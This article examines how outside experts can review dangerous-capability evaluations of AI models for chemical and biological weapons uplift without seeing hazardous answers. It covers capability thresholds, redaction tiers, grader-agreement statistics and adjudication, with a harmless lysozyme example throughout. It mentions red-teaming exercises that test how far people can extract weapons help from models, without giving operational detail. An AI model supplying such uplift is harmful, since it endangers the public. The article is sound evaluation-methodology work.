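# Independent expert review of dangerous-capability results in AI when the details cannot be shared

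## Why experts are asked to judge answers they may not read

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and some governments run them too, on subjects including biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. A company that finds a dangerous ability is supposed to respond with stronger safeguards. Because the choice of safeguards depends on the result, people outside the company have reason to want a second opinion on whether it is right.

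Independent review of dangerous-capability results is difficult to arrange because many of the answers are long technical plans that only a specialist can judge. But a correct plan for making a weapon is also useful to anyone who wants to make one, and sending it to twenty specialists would spread dangerous information. Outside review therefore relies on a few experts who read everything and publish little of it, or on a larger number who judge without seeing the full answer.

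### What the tests measure and what they trigger

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators identify the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks (harmless tasks that need the same skills as the harmful ones), and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it can, the result triggers some action, such as holding back the release. The procedure assumes that a model that fails the proxy tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability, which is true only if the harm cannot be done without the skills the proxy tasks measure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to check this, evaluators must understand the routes to harm as well as an attacker would, which takes a lot of domain knowledge.

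In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a model proves an ability by passing such a test, but a failure may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type on one benchmark. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. It is therefore much harder for an expert to confirm that a model cannot do something than to confirm that it can.

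The action at the end of the procedure usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer sets in advance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the idea in its post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as an "if-then" commitment, in which stricter safeguards follow if a model exceeds a certain level. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and their current wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

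CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. With the model, a well-resourced team could develop such a weapon from start to finish, whereas otherwise it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic defines "well-resourced" as having, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a "small number" as something like hundreds of people. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with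 only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Even with the footnotes, neither definition specifies a test score. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the CB-2 verdict depends mostly on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful help from a model and report how far they got. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's CB-2 decision on a later model but complained that nobody outside the company knows what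 higher number would have changed it.

### Why a score needs an expert, and an outside one

A program can grade a multiple-choice question, but it can misjudge an open answer. As a harmless example, suppose someone asks a model for a plan to purify lysozyme, a common enzyme that teaching laboratories extract from hen's egg white. A standard method uses a column packed with material that lysozyme sticks to, while the rest of the egg white washes through. The model instead proposes a column that holds most of the other proteins and lets the lysozyme run out of the bottom. A program that compares this plan with a list of accepted answers marks it wrong. A biochemist sees that it can work, because under the right conditions lysozyme carries the opposite electrical charge to most of the other proteins. The plan must also tell the reader to keep the liquid that runs through, because it contains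 the enzyme.

Anthropic reports the same trouble with a real automated test about evading the screening of DNA orders. Its card says the scoring may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not function biologically, and the company intends to drop the test. The card also reports that the model made errors of scale in its plans and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. A grader without the relevant training would presumably miss them too.

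That explains why an expert is needed, but not why the expert should come from outside the company. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that card itself. A developer in this position chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and judges whether the result crosses a threshold that the developer set. It also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells the model and crossing a threshold means more filters and more refusals for customers. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company's filing for a stock-market listing warns investors about weapons misuse. None of this makes the verdicts wrong, and Anthropic has made the cautious choice of treating its models as having CB-1 capabilities while conceding that it is hard to be sure they do. But a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the developer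 decided a close case honestly or in its own interest.

### Why the answers stay closed

The first reason is that the answers could be misused. An answer is hazardous because of its operational detail, meaning the specific steps, materials, sequences or code that would let a reader carry out the harmful task. Some people do look for such detail. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

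Developers may also withhold details for legal and commercial reasons. Anthropic's policy lists the grounds on which it may redact parts of its public risk reports: export controls, national security restrictions, contracts with third parties, trade secrets and training methods, public safety, and personal privacy. Some of these have nothing to do with danger. Readers cannot tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a training method or a weapon-related result, so it matters that Anthropic undertakes to disclose every redaction and to aim to justify each one briefly. Classification is stricter than the other restrictions because neither a developer nor a willing expert can waive it.

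Test questions also lose their value if they leak. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, so if a question and its answer circulate online, the next model may be trained on both. A high score could then reflect memory rather than the skill the testers wanted to measure. This is true of harmless questions too, so even a test about lysozyme would have to stay private.

How much to publish thus depends on the piece of information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a scheme in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of an AI and biology test into three tiers, with an asterisk marking items whose tier may change depending on the result.

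| Tier | Who may see it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; profile of the participants; models tested\*; task examples\*; method of analysis\*; key high-level findings\*; limitations of the study |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; high-level account of how testers enhanced the model\* |
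| 3. Private disclosure | Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Under the scheme's rules, a public report on a benchmark should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Details of a vulnerability may be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Member firms shaped the scheme in expert discussions, so the companies under review helped decide what reviewers should see. Not all the experts agreed with the outcome, and many wanted the public tier to include the techniques for enhancing a model.

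Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that a developer should publish more when it claims that a model lacks an ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level. The public then learns least about the most serious results, and readers may take the lack of detail as a sign that testing found something worrying.

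### Three questions inside one review

"Experts reviewed the results" can mean that they judged any of three things: whether the answer is correct and would work, whether it would help a particular person, or how much risk it poses to everybody else. The lysozyme plan may be entirely correct and still be useless to a biochemist who already knows it, while it might save a student days of reading. The risk is negligible in both cases, because nobody can do much harm with an enzyme from egg white.

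This help is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. The cleanest way to measure it is a controlled trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans with a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. A grader in such a trial judges only how good each plan is. Measuring uplift requires comparing the groups, so no expert could determine it from a single plan.

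As a shortcut, red-teaming exercises have experts estimate uplift directly. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave its experts two scales. Feasibility runs from 0 (critical gaps or fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a credible path that a motivated expert could follow without significant changes). Uplift runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, while the biologists' median uplift score was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The feasibility scores also call for caution, since experts guided the model as it produced the scenarios and probably deserve some of the credit.

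The scores can also conflict. In the exercise that thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet the graders' estimates implied a large time saving, since reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Risk depends on how many people would attempt what an answer describes, whether they can get access to the model, and whether its safeguards hold, none of which appears in the answer. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from known weapons as low but "still not negligible" after taking its safeguards into account. Those safeguards can lapse without any change in the model's ability. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on one such lapse, which the company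 disclosed in its August risk report. A virologist who grades a plan has no special insight into these factors, and a security specialist who does may be unable to tell whether the plan would work.

### Who sees what

Outside experts can judge an answer under four basic arrangements, which differ in how much of the answer is disclosed. The lysozyme plan can serve as an example for each, treated as if it were secret.

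In the most familiar arrangement, experts with clearance, called full-detail graders, read and score the complete answer, and everyone else sees only the verdict. For example, three biochemists read the lysozyme plan, notice the unusual column, check that the plan keeps the liquid and score it as feasible. The public learns that three experts gave it 3 out of 3. The graders can settle whether the plan is correct, at least to their own satisfaction, and can make an informed guess about uplift. Outsiders cannot tell whether the graders thought about the column or skimmed past it, so trust in the verdict depends on who the graders are, who chose them and whether they scored independently.

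The next possibility is to give reviewers a redacted or abstracted record. Anyone who judges from a summary, a score sheet, an outcome or a redacted record is a restricted-view reviewer. For the lysozyme plan, this person might get the rubric, the three score sheets and the list of steps with the column, solutions and quantities blacked out. They can check that the steps come in a sensible order, that the rubric covers the places where a purification usually fails and that the totals add up. They may notice that one grader marked down the separation step, but they cannot tell whether that grader was right, because the type of column is redacted. A summary is easier to read, but the reviewer has to rely on the choice of details made by whoever wrote "separate the proteins by charge". The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted. A redacted record is more useful for judging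 risk than correctness, since much of the argument about safeguards and likely attackers can survive redaction.

Reviewers can also judge an outcome without seeing the plan. A technician follows the plan in private and gives the reviewer a tube of the enzyme, or just a measurement of its activity per milligram of protein. The unusual column doesn't complicate this review, because the reviewer only has to check whether the enzyme came out pure. But the reviewer can't see how much the technician contributed. A skilled technician may have kept the liquid without being told to, so a faulty plan could pass. The outcome supports a claim about uplift only if a second technician tried the same task without the model. With a real weapon, nobody can run the experiment, so the outcome has to come from a proxy task, and its value as evidence depends on how well that task represents the real one.

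In the last arrangement, nobody outside the developer sees any content, and outsiders rely on a technical proof instead. The simplest tool is a hash commitment, a published digital fingerprint of a secret document. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the lysozyme plan before grading begins. If a court or regulator later obtains the file, it can check that nobody has swapped or edited the plan since that date. More elaborate methods aim to show that a particular scoring program ran on that file and returned a particular score. Even with a valid proof, the score will be wrong if the program compares plans with an answer key that lists only the standard column.

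## How disagreement between expert graders is measured and settled

When full-detail graders score an answer that nobody else may read, outsiders have little evidence of the score's reliability except how far the graders agreed. Suppose two cleared biochemists read the lysozyme plan separately, and one passes it while the other fails it. Either someone has made a mistake or they are applying different standards, and a reader who cannot see the plan cannot tell which. If the developer publishes the information, the reader can learn how often graders disagree like this and what the testers did about it.

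*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. When people grade the answers, developers must at least report whether agreement was high. For full credit, they must also give a suitable agreement statistic, the number of independent graders per answer and the procedure for settling disagreements. If a test has too few questions for a statistic to mean much, they should say so and describe the disagreements in words. Developers can publish all of this without revealing operational detail. But several statistics are available, and the same grades can show excellent agreement on one and mediocre agreement on another.

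### Agreement beyond luck

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers that two graders grade the same. It is fine for a quick check, but it includes agreement by chance. Two graders who each toss a coin for every answer will agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It fits two graders who sort the same answers into categories, such as pass and fail:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

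Here p_o is the proportion of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own pass rate but graded at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that.

The chance term can make a large difference. Here are two pairs of graders who both agree on 90 of 100 answers.

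| | Passes are rare | Passes are common |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader passes | 10 | 50 |
| Both pass | 5 | 45 |
| Only one passes | 10 | 10 |
| Both fail | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

If a model rarely produces a workable dangerous plan, its results will look like the left column. Most of the agreement there is on answers that both graders failed. At least one grader passed 15 of the answers, and the two agreed on only 5 of those, yet a safety decision depends on these 15. Even a grader who fails all 100 answers without reading them will have 97% agreement with a colleague who passes three, although kappa for that pair is zero.

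Kappa falls as successes become rarer, even if the graders stay equally good. Suppose two graders each judge 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of answers regardless of how many are successful, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If half the answers are successful, kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are, it is 0.25. The lower figure may understate the graders' skill, but it also reflects a real problem. When only 5% of answers are successful, each grader passes about 14 in 100, and 9 or 10 of those are failures. A developer would do best to publish the counts behind kappa as well (both passed, only one passed, both failed), since they don't reveal how to make anything.

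Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on an ordered scale like the 0-to-3 feasibility scale that Anthropic gave its red-teamers. A split between 0 and 3 is a dispute about whether the plan works at all, which is much more serious than a split between 2 and 3. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement according to its size. Many researchers square the gap between scores, so a three-point split counts nine times as much as a one-point split. The weights affect the result, so a report should state them.

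Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient when there are more than two graders or when some grades are missing, as may happen when cleared experts have time to grade only part of the set. Its formula is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed between graders and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the grades were shuffled among the answers. It works with categories, ranks or numerical scores.

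For numerical scores from the same panel, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. ICC(2,1) describes the reliability of one grader's score, and it counts it as disagreement when one grader is consistently stricter than another. ICC(2,k) describes the reliability of the average score of k graders, and is higher because the graders' individual errors partly cancel out. Both depend on how varied the answers are. If all the answers are equally weak, the ICC will be low even when the graders' scores are close, because there is hardly any real difference to detect.

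An ICC below 0.40 is customarily considered poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or above excellent. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) applies these ICC cut-offs to its own data. For alpha, 0.80 is good and 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value. These are rules of thumb, and no cut-off can establish how much disagreement is tolerable when a company's release of a model depends on the verdict.

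Reports sometimes also include a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers, regardless of how strict each grader is. If one grader scores every answer 20 points higher than the other, their rank correlation is still perfect, even if their scores fall on opposite sides of a pass mark every time.

### Two panels, two very different results

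*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among experts on the kind of material that dangerous-capability evaluations produce. It is a framework for comparing commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. Each model gets two scores from 0 to 100: a defence score for how well the model resists repeated requests for help, and a harm score for how usable its text is when it complies. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, does the routine scoring.

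To check the judge, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 of the conversations for defence and 50 responses for harm. They saw neither the model's name nor the judge's score. The experts agreed closely, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.912 for defence and 0.853 for harm. Alpha was 0.800 and 0.817. When Jin and colleagues reduced the scores to overall verdicts, kappa was 0.71 and 0.68, which is respectable but well below the ICC values. How closely the panel appears to agree therefore depends on which figure is reported.

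Much of the remaining disagreement came from one strict grader, whose defence scores averaged 51.2, against 62.9 and 62.1 for the other two, and whose harm scores were also lower. This grader scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched the grader's harm scores to cover the full range, the ICC rose from 0.853 to 0.907.

The experts agreed least about innovation, the part of the harm score that measures how far an answer goes beyond public sources. One expert gave an average of 9.8 points out of 25, while the others gave 4.4 and 4.1, and alpha fell to 0.535. Innovation is the rubric item closest to a measure of uplift. The experts mostly agreed on whether an answer was complete and usable, but agreed less on how much it added to what a reader could already look up. This was only one panel of three experts, but the result is a reason to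 distrust a single agreement figure for a test that combines the two judgments.

Jafari and colleagues found much less agreement in a different field. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health, using a five-point scale for each of eight factors, including correctness, empathy and likely harm. They did not know which model had written each response, and they had attended a 90-minute session to practise with the scale and discuss their differences. The pooled ICC(2,1) was still only 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.525, which counts as fair.

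The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm than about responses to ADHD. They agreed least on whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear (ICC 0.087, alpha −0.203). One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4.

Jafari and colleagues correctly take the negative alpha as a sign of systematic disagreement, but it does not mean that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. If one grader gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another. A negative alpha can therefore come entirely from a difference in standards, and readers cannot tell from alpha alone whether that difference is justified.

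Measured agreement was higher among the chemists and biologists than among the psychiatrists, but the figures are hard to compare because the studies used different scales and different mixes of answers. The psychiatrists' overall averages all fell between about 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so their ICC may be low partly because the responses were similar in quality. The subjects also differ. A purification either yields the enzyme or does not, whereas one of the psychiatrists remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response". Nobody can test a weapon the way they would test a purification, however, and there is no simple test of how much a plan would help a beginner.

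### Automated graders

Experts with the right clearance are scarce and expensive. A report on automated graders by RAND, a US research organisation, describes the cost of human grading as a bottleneck in testing open-ended tasks. An automated grader would cost less and reduce the number of people who read hazardous answers, but someone still has to show that it grades as an expert would.

In FUSE, the automated judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.777 for defence and 0.627 for harm. But its scores were higher on average, by 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 points for harm. Because a higher defence score means a safer model, the judge overstated both the models' resistance and the danger of their answers.

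The judge's defence score was typically 3.5 points too high on conversations that most of the experts called safe, and 46 points too high on those they called unsafe. A fixed correction would therefore not have worked, and the error was largest in the cases that mattered most. Jin and colleagues use the score to rank models and not to measure absolute risk for this reason. That is sensible, but a capability threshold is an absolute level, so a ranking cannot show whether a model has crossed it.

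RAND researchers tried automated grading on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both ordinary research and misuse. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that a model can provide relevant instructions, but concluded that the autograder's accuracy needs more rigorous study before anyone can draw decisive conclusions about it. They also want to improve how their rubrics handle clarity and the order of steps. McCaslin and colleagues cite this project as one in which the researchers had to correct grading criteria that were too rigid at first.

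Agreement also depends on how many categories the scale has. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, compared an automated grader with reference grades on short answers to harmless science questions. Moving from two categories (correct and incorrect) to five lowered kappa from 0.51 to 0.34 and accuracy from 76% to 57%. They then ran the grader ten times on each answer and kept a grade only when enough of the runs agreed, leaving the rest for a person. At the strictest setting on the five-category scale, they kept grades for 54% of the answers, and 64.1% of those grades were correct. Handing difficult answers to a person is a reasonable precaution, but a grader's consistency is weak evidence that its grades are correct.

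### Mistakes, strictness and real differences

Experts can give different scores for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one reason may do harm with another. A biochemist grading the lysozyme plan, for example, might overlook the sentence telling the reader to keep the liquid that runs through the column, and fail the plan for throwing the enzyme away. This careless error should disappear when a colleague points to the sentence. Testers can estimate how common such errors are by giving graders some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without telling them which. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each response only once, so they could not measure this.

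Another biochemist might read the plan correctly but take off a point because it gives no temperature, as they do with every plan that omits one. This strictness is visible in a grader's average score over many answers. Testers can reduce it beforehand by giving graders example answers for each score, or adjust for it afterwards, as Jin and colleagues did with their strict expert. The adjustment is harmless for ranking models but risky near a pass mark, because the strict grader may be the one who has set the right standard, and moving those scores towards the majority could change whether the model passes.

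Rereading and rescaling will not remove a real difference of professional view. Two biochemists may agree on every fact about the plan and still disagree about whether a student could follow it, because one has taught students and the other has only worked with experienced technicians. Similarly, the psychiatrist who gave so many 2s explained in an interview that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication cannot settle such a dispute, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

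A vote would probably settle nothing, but part of the psychiatrists' dispute came from asking them for one score on two separate matters. A rubric could have asked whether the response stated that it came from an AI, and whether it suggested professional help. The psychiatrists would surely have agreed on most of those answers. They would still have disagreed, but openly, about which of the two is necessary, and whoever wrote the safety policy could then have settled that question and stated the decision. Separate questions would also help with expert scores in uplift trials and severity ratings of software flaws.

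### Averages, votes and discussions

Averaging is the easiest way to combine scores, and it works well against small random errors, but it works badly when experts disagree about whether a plan would work. If one expert scores a plan 0 for feasibility and another scores it 3, the average of 1.5 implies that the plan is moderately feasible, which neither expert believes. For a dangerous capability, the average also hides the most worrying fact, that a qualified person believes the plan would work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports usually include the highest score as well as the mean, because a single dangerous answer may matter more than the typical one.

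A majority vote at least gives a verdict that some grader holds, and it can be more accurate than any one grader. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4% of cases. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, so adding two graders cuts the error rate almost in half, from 20% to 10.4%.

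Majority voting improves accuracy only to the extent that graders make independent mistakes. If all three graders misjudge the same 20% of answers, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one grader. If half of each grader's mistakes are on answers that all three misjudge and the other half are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Cleared graders are likely to share some mistakes because they come from a small field, may have trained in the same laboratories, and work from the same rubric. If the rubric wrongly requires lysozyme to stick to the column, three graders who follow it will all fail the unusual plan, and their agreement statistics will look perfect.

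A passing verdict is also less reliable when few answers actually work. If five of 100 answers work, this panel of independent graders, each right 80% of the time, would on average pass four or five of them, along with about ten that do not work. The majority verdict is still worth using, but a developer would be wise to have someone recheck every answer the panel passed.

Discussion is a natural way to correct careless errors, since one grader can show another the sentence they missed. But it also lets a senior or confident expert sway the others. Jafari and colleagues worry that long calibration sessions would produce conformity rather than independent judgement, and the same worry applies to discussions about a score. The usual protection is to have graders record their scores before they talk, and to keep those scores afterwards. In a specimen report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote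 to illustrate their standard, the graders talk for 15 minutes and drop the question if they cannot agree. This makes the data cleaner, but in a test of dangerous capability it may remove the answers that come closest to success.

The testers can instead call in a third grader. If this person scores the answer without seeing the earlier grades, the result is a three-person vote. A senior expert who first reads both graders' reasons can focus on the point in dispute, but may be swayed by whichever grader writes better, and alone decides the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissent and that a single decision-maker can have too much influence.

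A Delphi panel is designed to give experts the benefit of discussion without the social pressure. Each expert rates the question privately and gives reasons. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, without names, and asks them to rate again. After a few rounds the ratings often move closer together. Because the summary is anonymous, nobody has to back down in public, and a junior expert's argument is not discounted against a professor's. But the panel may converge because people are tired of disagreeing, and McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers have found selection bias in how Delphi panels recruit their members. Secrecy is a further difficulty because the reasons will often contain operational detail ("this fails because..."). Either every panellist needs clearance or someone has to edit the feedback, which may remove the reason an expert should change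 a rating. Delphi therefore seems better suited to questions about thresholds, attackers and the meaning of "significant help" than to whether a particular step works.

### How clinical trials do it

Medicine has a well-developed system for settling expert disagreements about confidential records. A large trial of a heart drug may count heart attacks among patients at hundreds of hospitals. Doctors sometimes disagree about what counts as a heart attack, and a doctor who knows which patients received the drug may unconsciously judge their symptoms differently. Many trials therefore send suspected cases to an endpoint committee, a group of specialists who do not treat the patients.

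Before cases in a clinical trial are reviewed, the organisers write a charter that defines each type of event and sets out what happens when reviewers disagree. When a hospital reports a suspected heart attack, trial staff collect the test results and notes, and remove anything that would reveal the patient's identity or treatment. Two specialists then typically classify the case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to another reviewer or to the full committee, which discusses it and records a decision.

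Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients not given the drug have a heart attack, compared with 80 of 1,000 patients given it. The drug has reduced heart attacks by 20%. If hospital doctors also mistake 50 cases of indigestion for heart attacks in each group, the counts become 150 and 130, and the reduction appears to be only 13%. If the doctors know who received the drug and make this mistake 50 times among patients not given it but only 30 times among patients given it, the counts become 150 and 110, and the reduction appears to be 27%. A blinded committee that recognises indigestion can correct both kinds of error.

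In practice the correction is often small, and the committee's verdicts may lead to much the same estimate of the drug's effect as the hospital doctors' own. Organisers can therefore spend a great deal on a committee that barely changes the result. But a trial with many doubtful cases may still need one, and organisers cannot know beforehand whether theirs will have many.

This is less reassuring for some dangerous-capability evaluations than for drug trials. A drug trial compares two groups, so errors that affect both equally partly cancel out. In the example with 50 false cases in each group, the difference between the groups is still 20 patients, even though the count in the untreated group is 50% too high. An uplift trial has the same advantage because it compares people with and without the model. But when a developer tests whether a model's answers reach a certain level, there is no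 comparison group, so a panel that passes too many answers will report too high a level.

The editing also differs, because trial staff remove clues about the treatment, which the specialists do not need, and leave in the medical evidence, while someone who redacts a hazardous plan has to remove the evidence itself. The endpoint committee is therefore a good precedent for full-detail graders, who could also work under a charter and without knowing which model wrote the answer. It gives much less reason to think that a restricted-view reviewer can reach the same verdict from an edited file.

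An adjudicator who sees only split decisions will never find a dangerous answer that both graders wrongly failed, just as a committee that sees only the suspected heart attacks hospitals send it will never find the ones the hospitals missed. A random sample of the answers that both graders failed should go to another cleared expert too.

### A path for a split between two cleared graders

The procedure below is a proposal drawn from the practices just described, not an account of what any developer does. It is based on the idea that people without clearance can help settle some disagreements if someone first identifies the kind of disagreement.

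Before grading begins, the testers set the rubric, the pass mark and the rule for settling disagreements. Two graders with access to the full details then score the answer separately and write down a reason for each score. A cleared coordinator, who should not work for the team that built the model, compares the two score sheets. If the graders disagree, each learns which passage the other relied on and may revise their scores once. The coordinator keeps a record of the original scores. Who settles any remaining disagreement depends on what it is about.

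| What the graders disagree about | What a restricted-view reviewer can be told | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer contains a certain passage | That a grader corrected a score, with the scores before and after | The graders, by rereading |
| How strict to be on every answer | Each grader's average and range, and the wording of the rubric | The restricted-view reviewer, if the rubric sets a standard |
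| Whether a step would work | Which general criterion is in dispute, and whether it affects the verdict | A cleared third grader |
| How skilled the user would be, or how much help is too much | Both positions, almost in full | Whoever set the threshold, in a public statement of the assumption |

A restricted-view reviewer should usually not learn where in the plan the alleged fault lies, because anyone who knows which step of a hazardous plan fails knows what to repair. If the lysozyme plan were secret, the reviewer might hear that one grader gave feasibility a 3 and the other a 0, that they disagree about whether the plan recovers its product, and that both have done similar work. The reviewer would not hear about the column or the liquid.

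The reviewer may well want to know more, so a cleared intermediary can pass questions to the graders and return short answers. Some useful questions are harmless, such as whether both graders read the complete and final answer, whether the dispute is about a fact or about the user's skill, whether the verdict would change if the disputed criterion were ignored, and how confident each grader is. The intermediary should turn down questions about materials, quantities or the order of steps. The number of questions also needs a limit, because answers that are harmless on their own can reveal sensitive details when combined. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from more than a million. The intermediary should keep a log and judge each question together with the ones before it.

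If the graders disagree about whether something would work, and the answer could change the verdict, a third grader with clearance must decide. A summary is not enough, because its author would have to decide which details matter, and that is what the graders disagree about. The third grader should score the answer before seeing the other two graders' score sheets, then read their reasons and confirm or change the score. Ideally, the third grader comes from a different laboratory or tradition, so that all three are less likely to share a mistake. If no suitable person has clearance, the developer should record the question as unresolved and act as if the more worrying of the two assessments were correct.

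The final record should include the original scores, the revised ones, the deciding vote and the dissent. A grader who is overruled should write one or two sentences for the public version, which the coordinator may check for operational detail but not rewrite. A sentence such as "One of three graders judged that the answer would not work without expert help" reveals very little, and the full reasons stay in the closed file. In their proposed standard, McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to describe notable disagreements about how to interpret results. Where a detail is too sensitive to publish, they recommend that an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, receive it and contribute a statement to the report. That statement could also confirm that the public sentences match the closed file and that no grader's objection has been left out.

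Testers could use harmless plans to study whether the restricted-view half of this procedure works. They would give experts a redacted record of a plan like the one for lysozyme, collect their verdicts, then show them the full text and count how many changed their minds. A separate group should see the full text from the start, because people may be slow to give up a verdict they have committed to. The number of changed verdicts would show how much a given style of redaction impairs grading. Something similar happened by accident, on a small scale, in FUSE. Seven of the conversations in the expert check were truncated, and when Jin and colleagues restored the missing text and repeated the scoring, the totals moved by no more than 8 points out of 100. But redaction could easily shift the scores by more, because it removes the details that make a plan work rather than whatever happens to come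 last.

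## Test questions whose answer keys experts have checked

Experts can settle many of their disagreements before anyone tests a model by writing questions with definite answers, checking each other's work and agreeing on an answer key. A program then scores the model against the key, so nobody has to grade a long hazardous plan. An outsider needs only the score and a record of how the experts made the key.

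Suppose a biochemist writes a question about a student who pours diluted egg white through a column that should hold the enzyme lysozyme, but the enzyme runs straight through. The question lists five possible causes: too much salt in the sample, column material with the wrong charge, more protein than the column can hold, egg white that came straight from the fridge, and too much column material. The writer marks the salt and the wrong charge as correct. Two other biochemists answer without seeing the key, and both also pick the excess protein, because a full column lets further enzyme through. The writer had overlooked this and adds it to the key. If the three still disagreed, they would reword the question or drop it.

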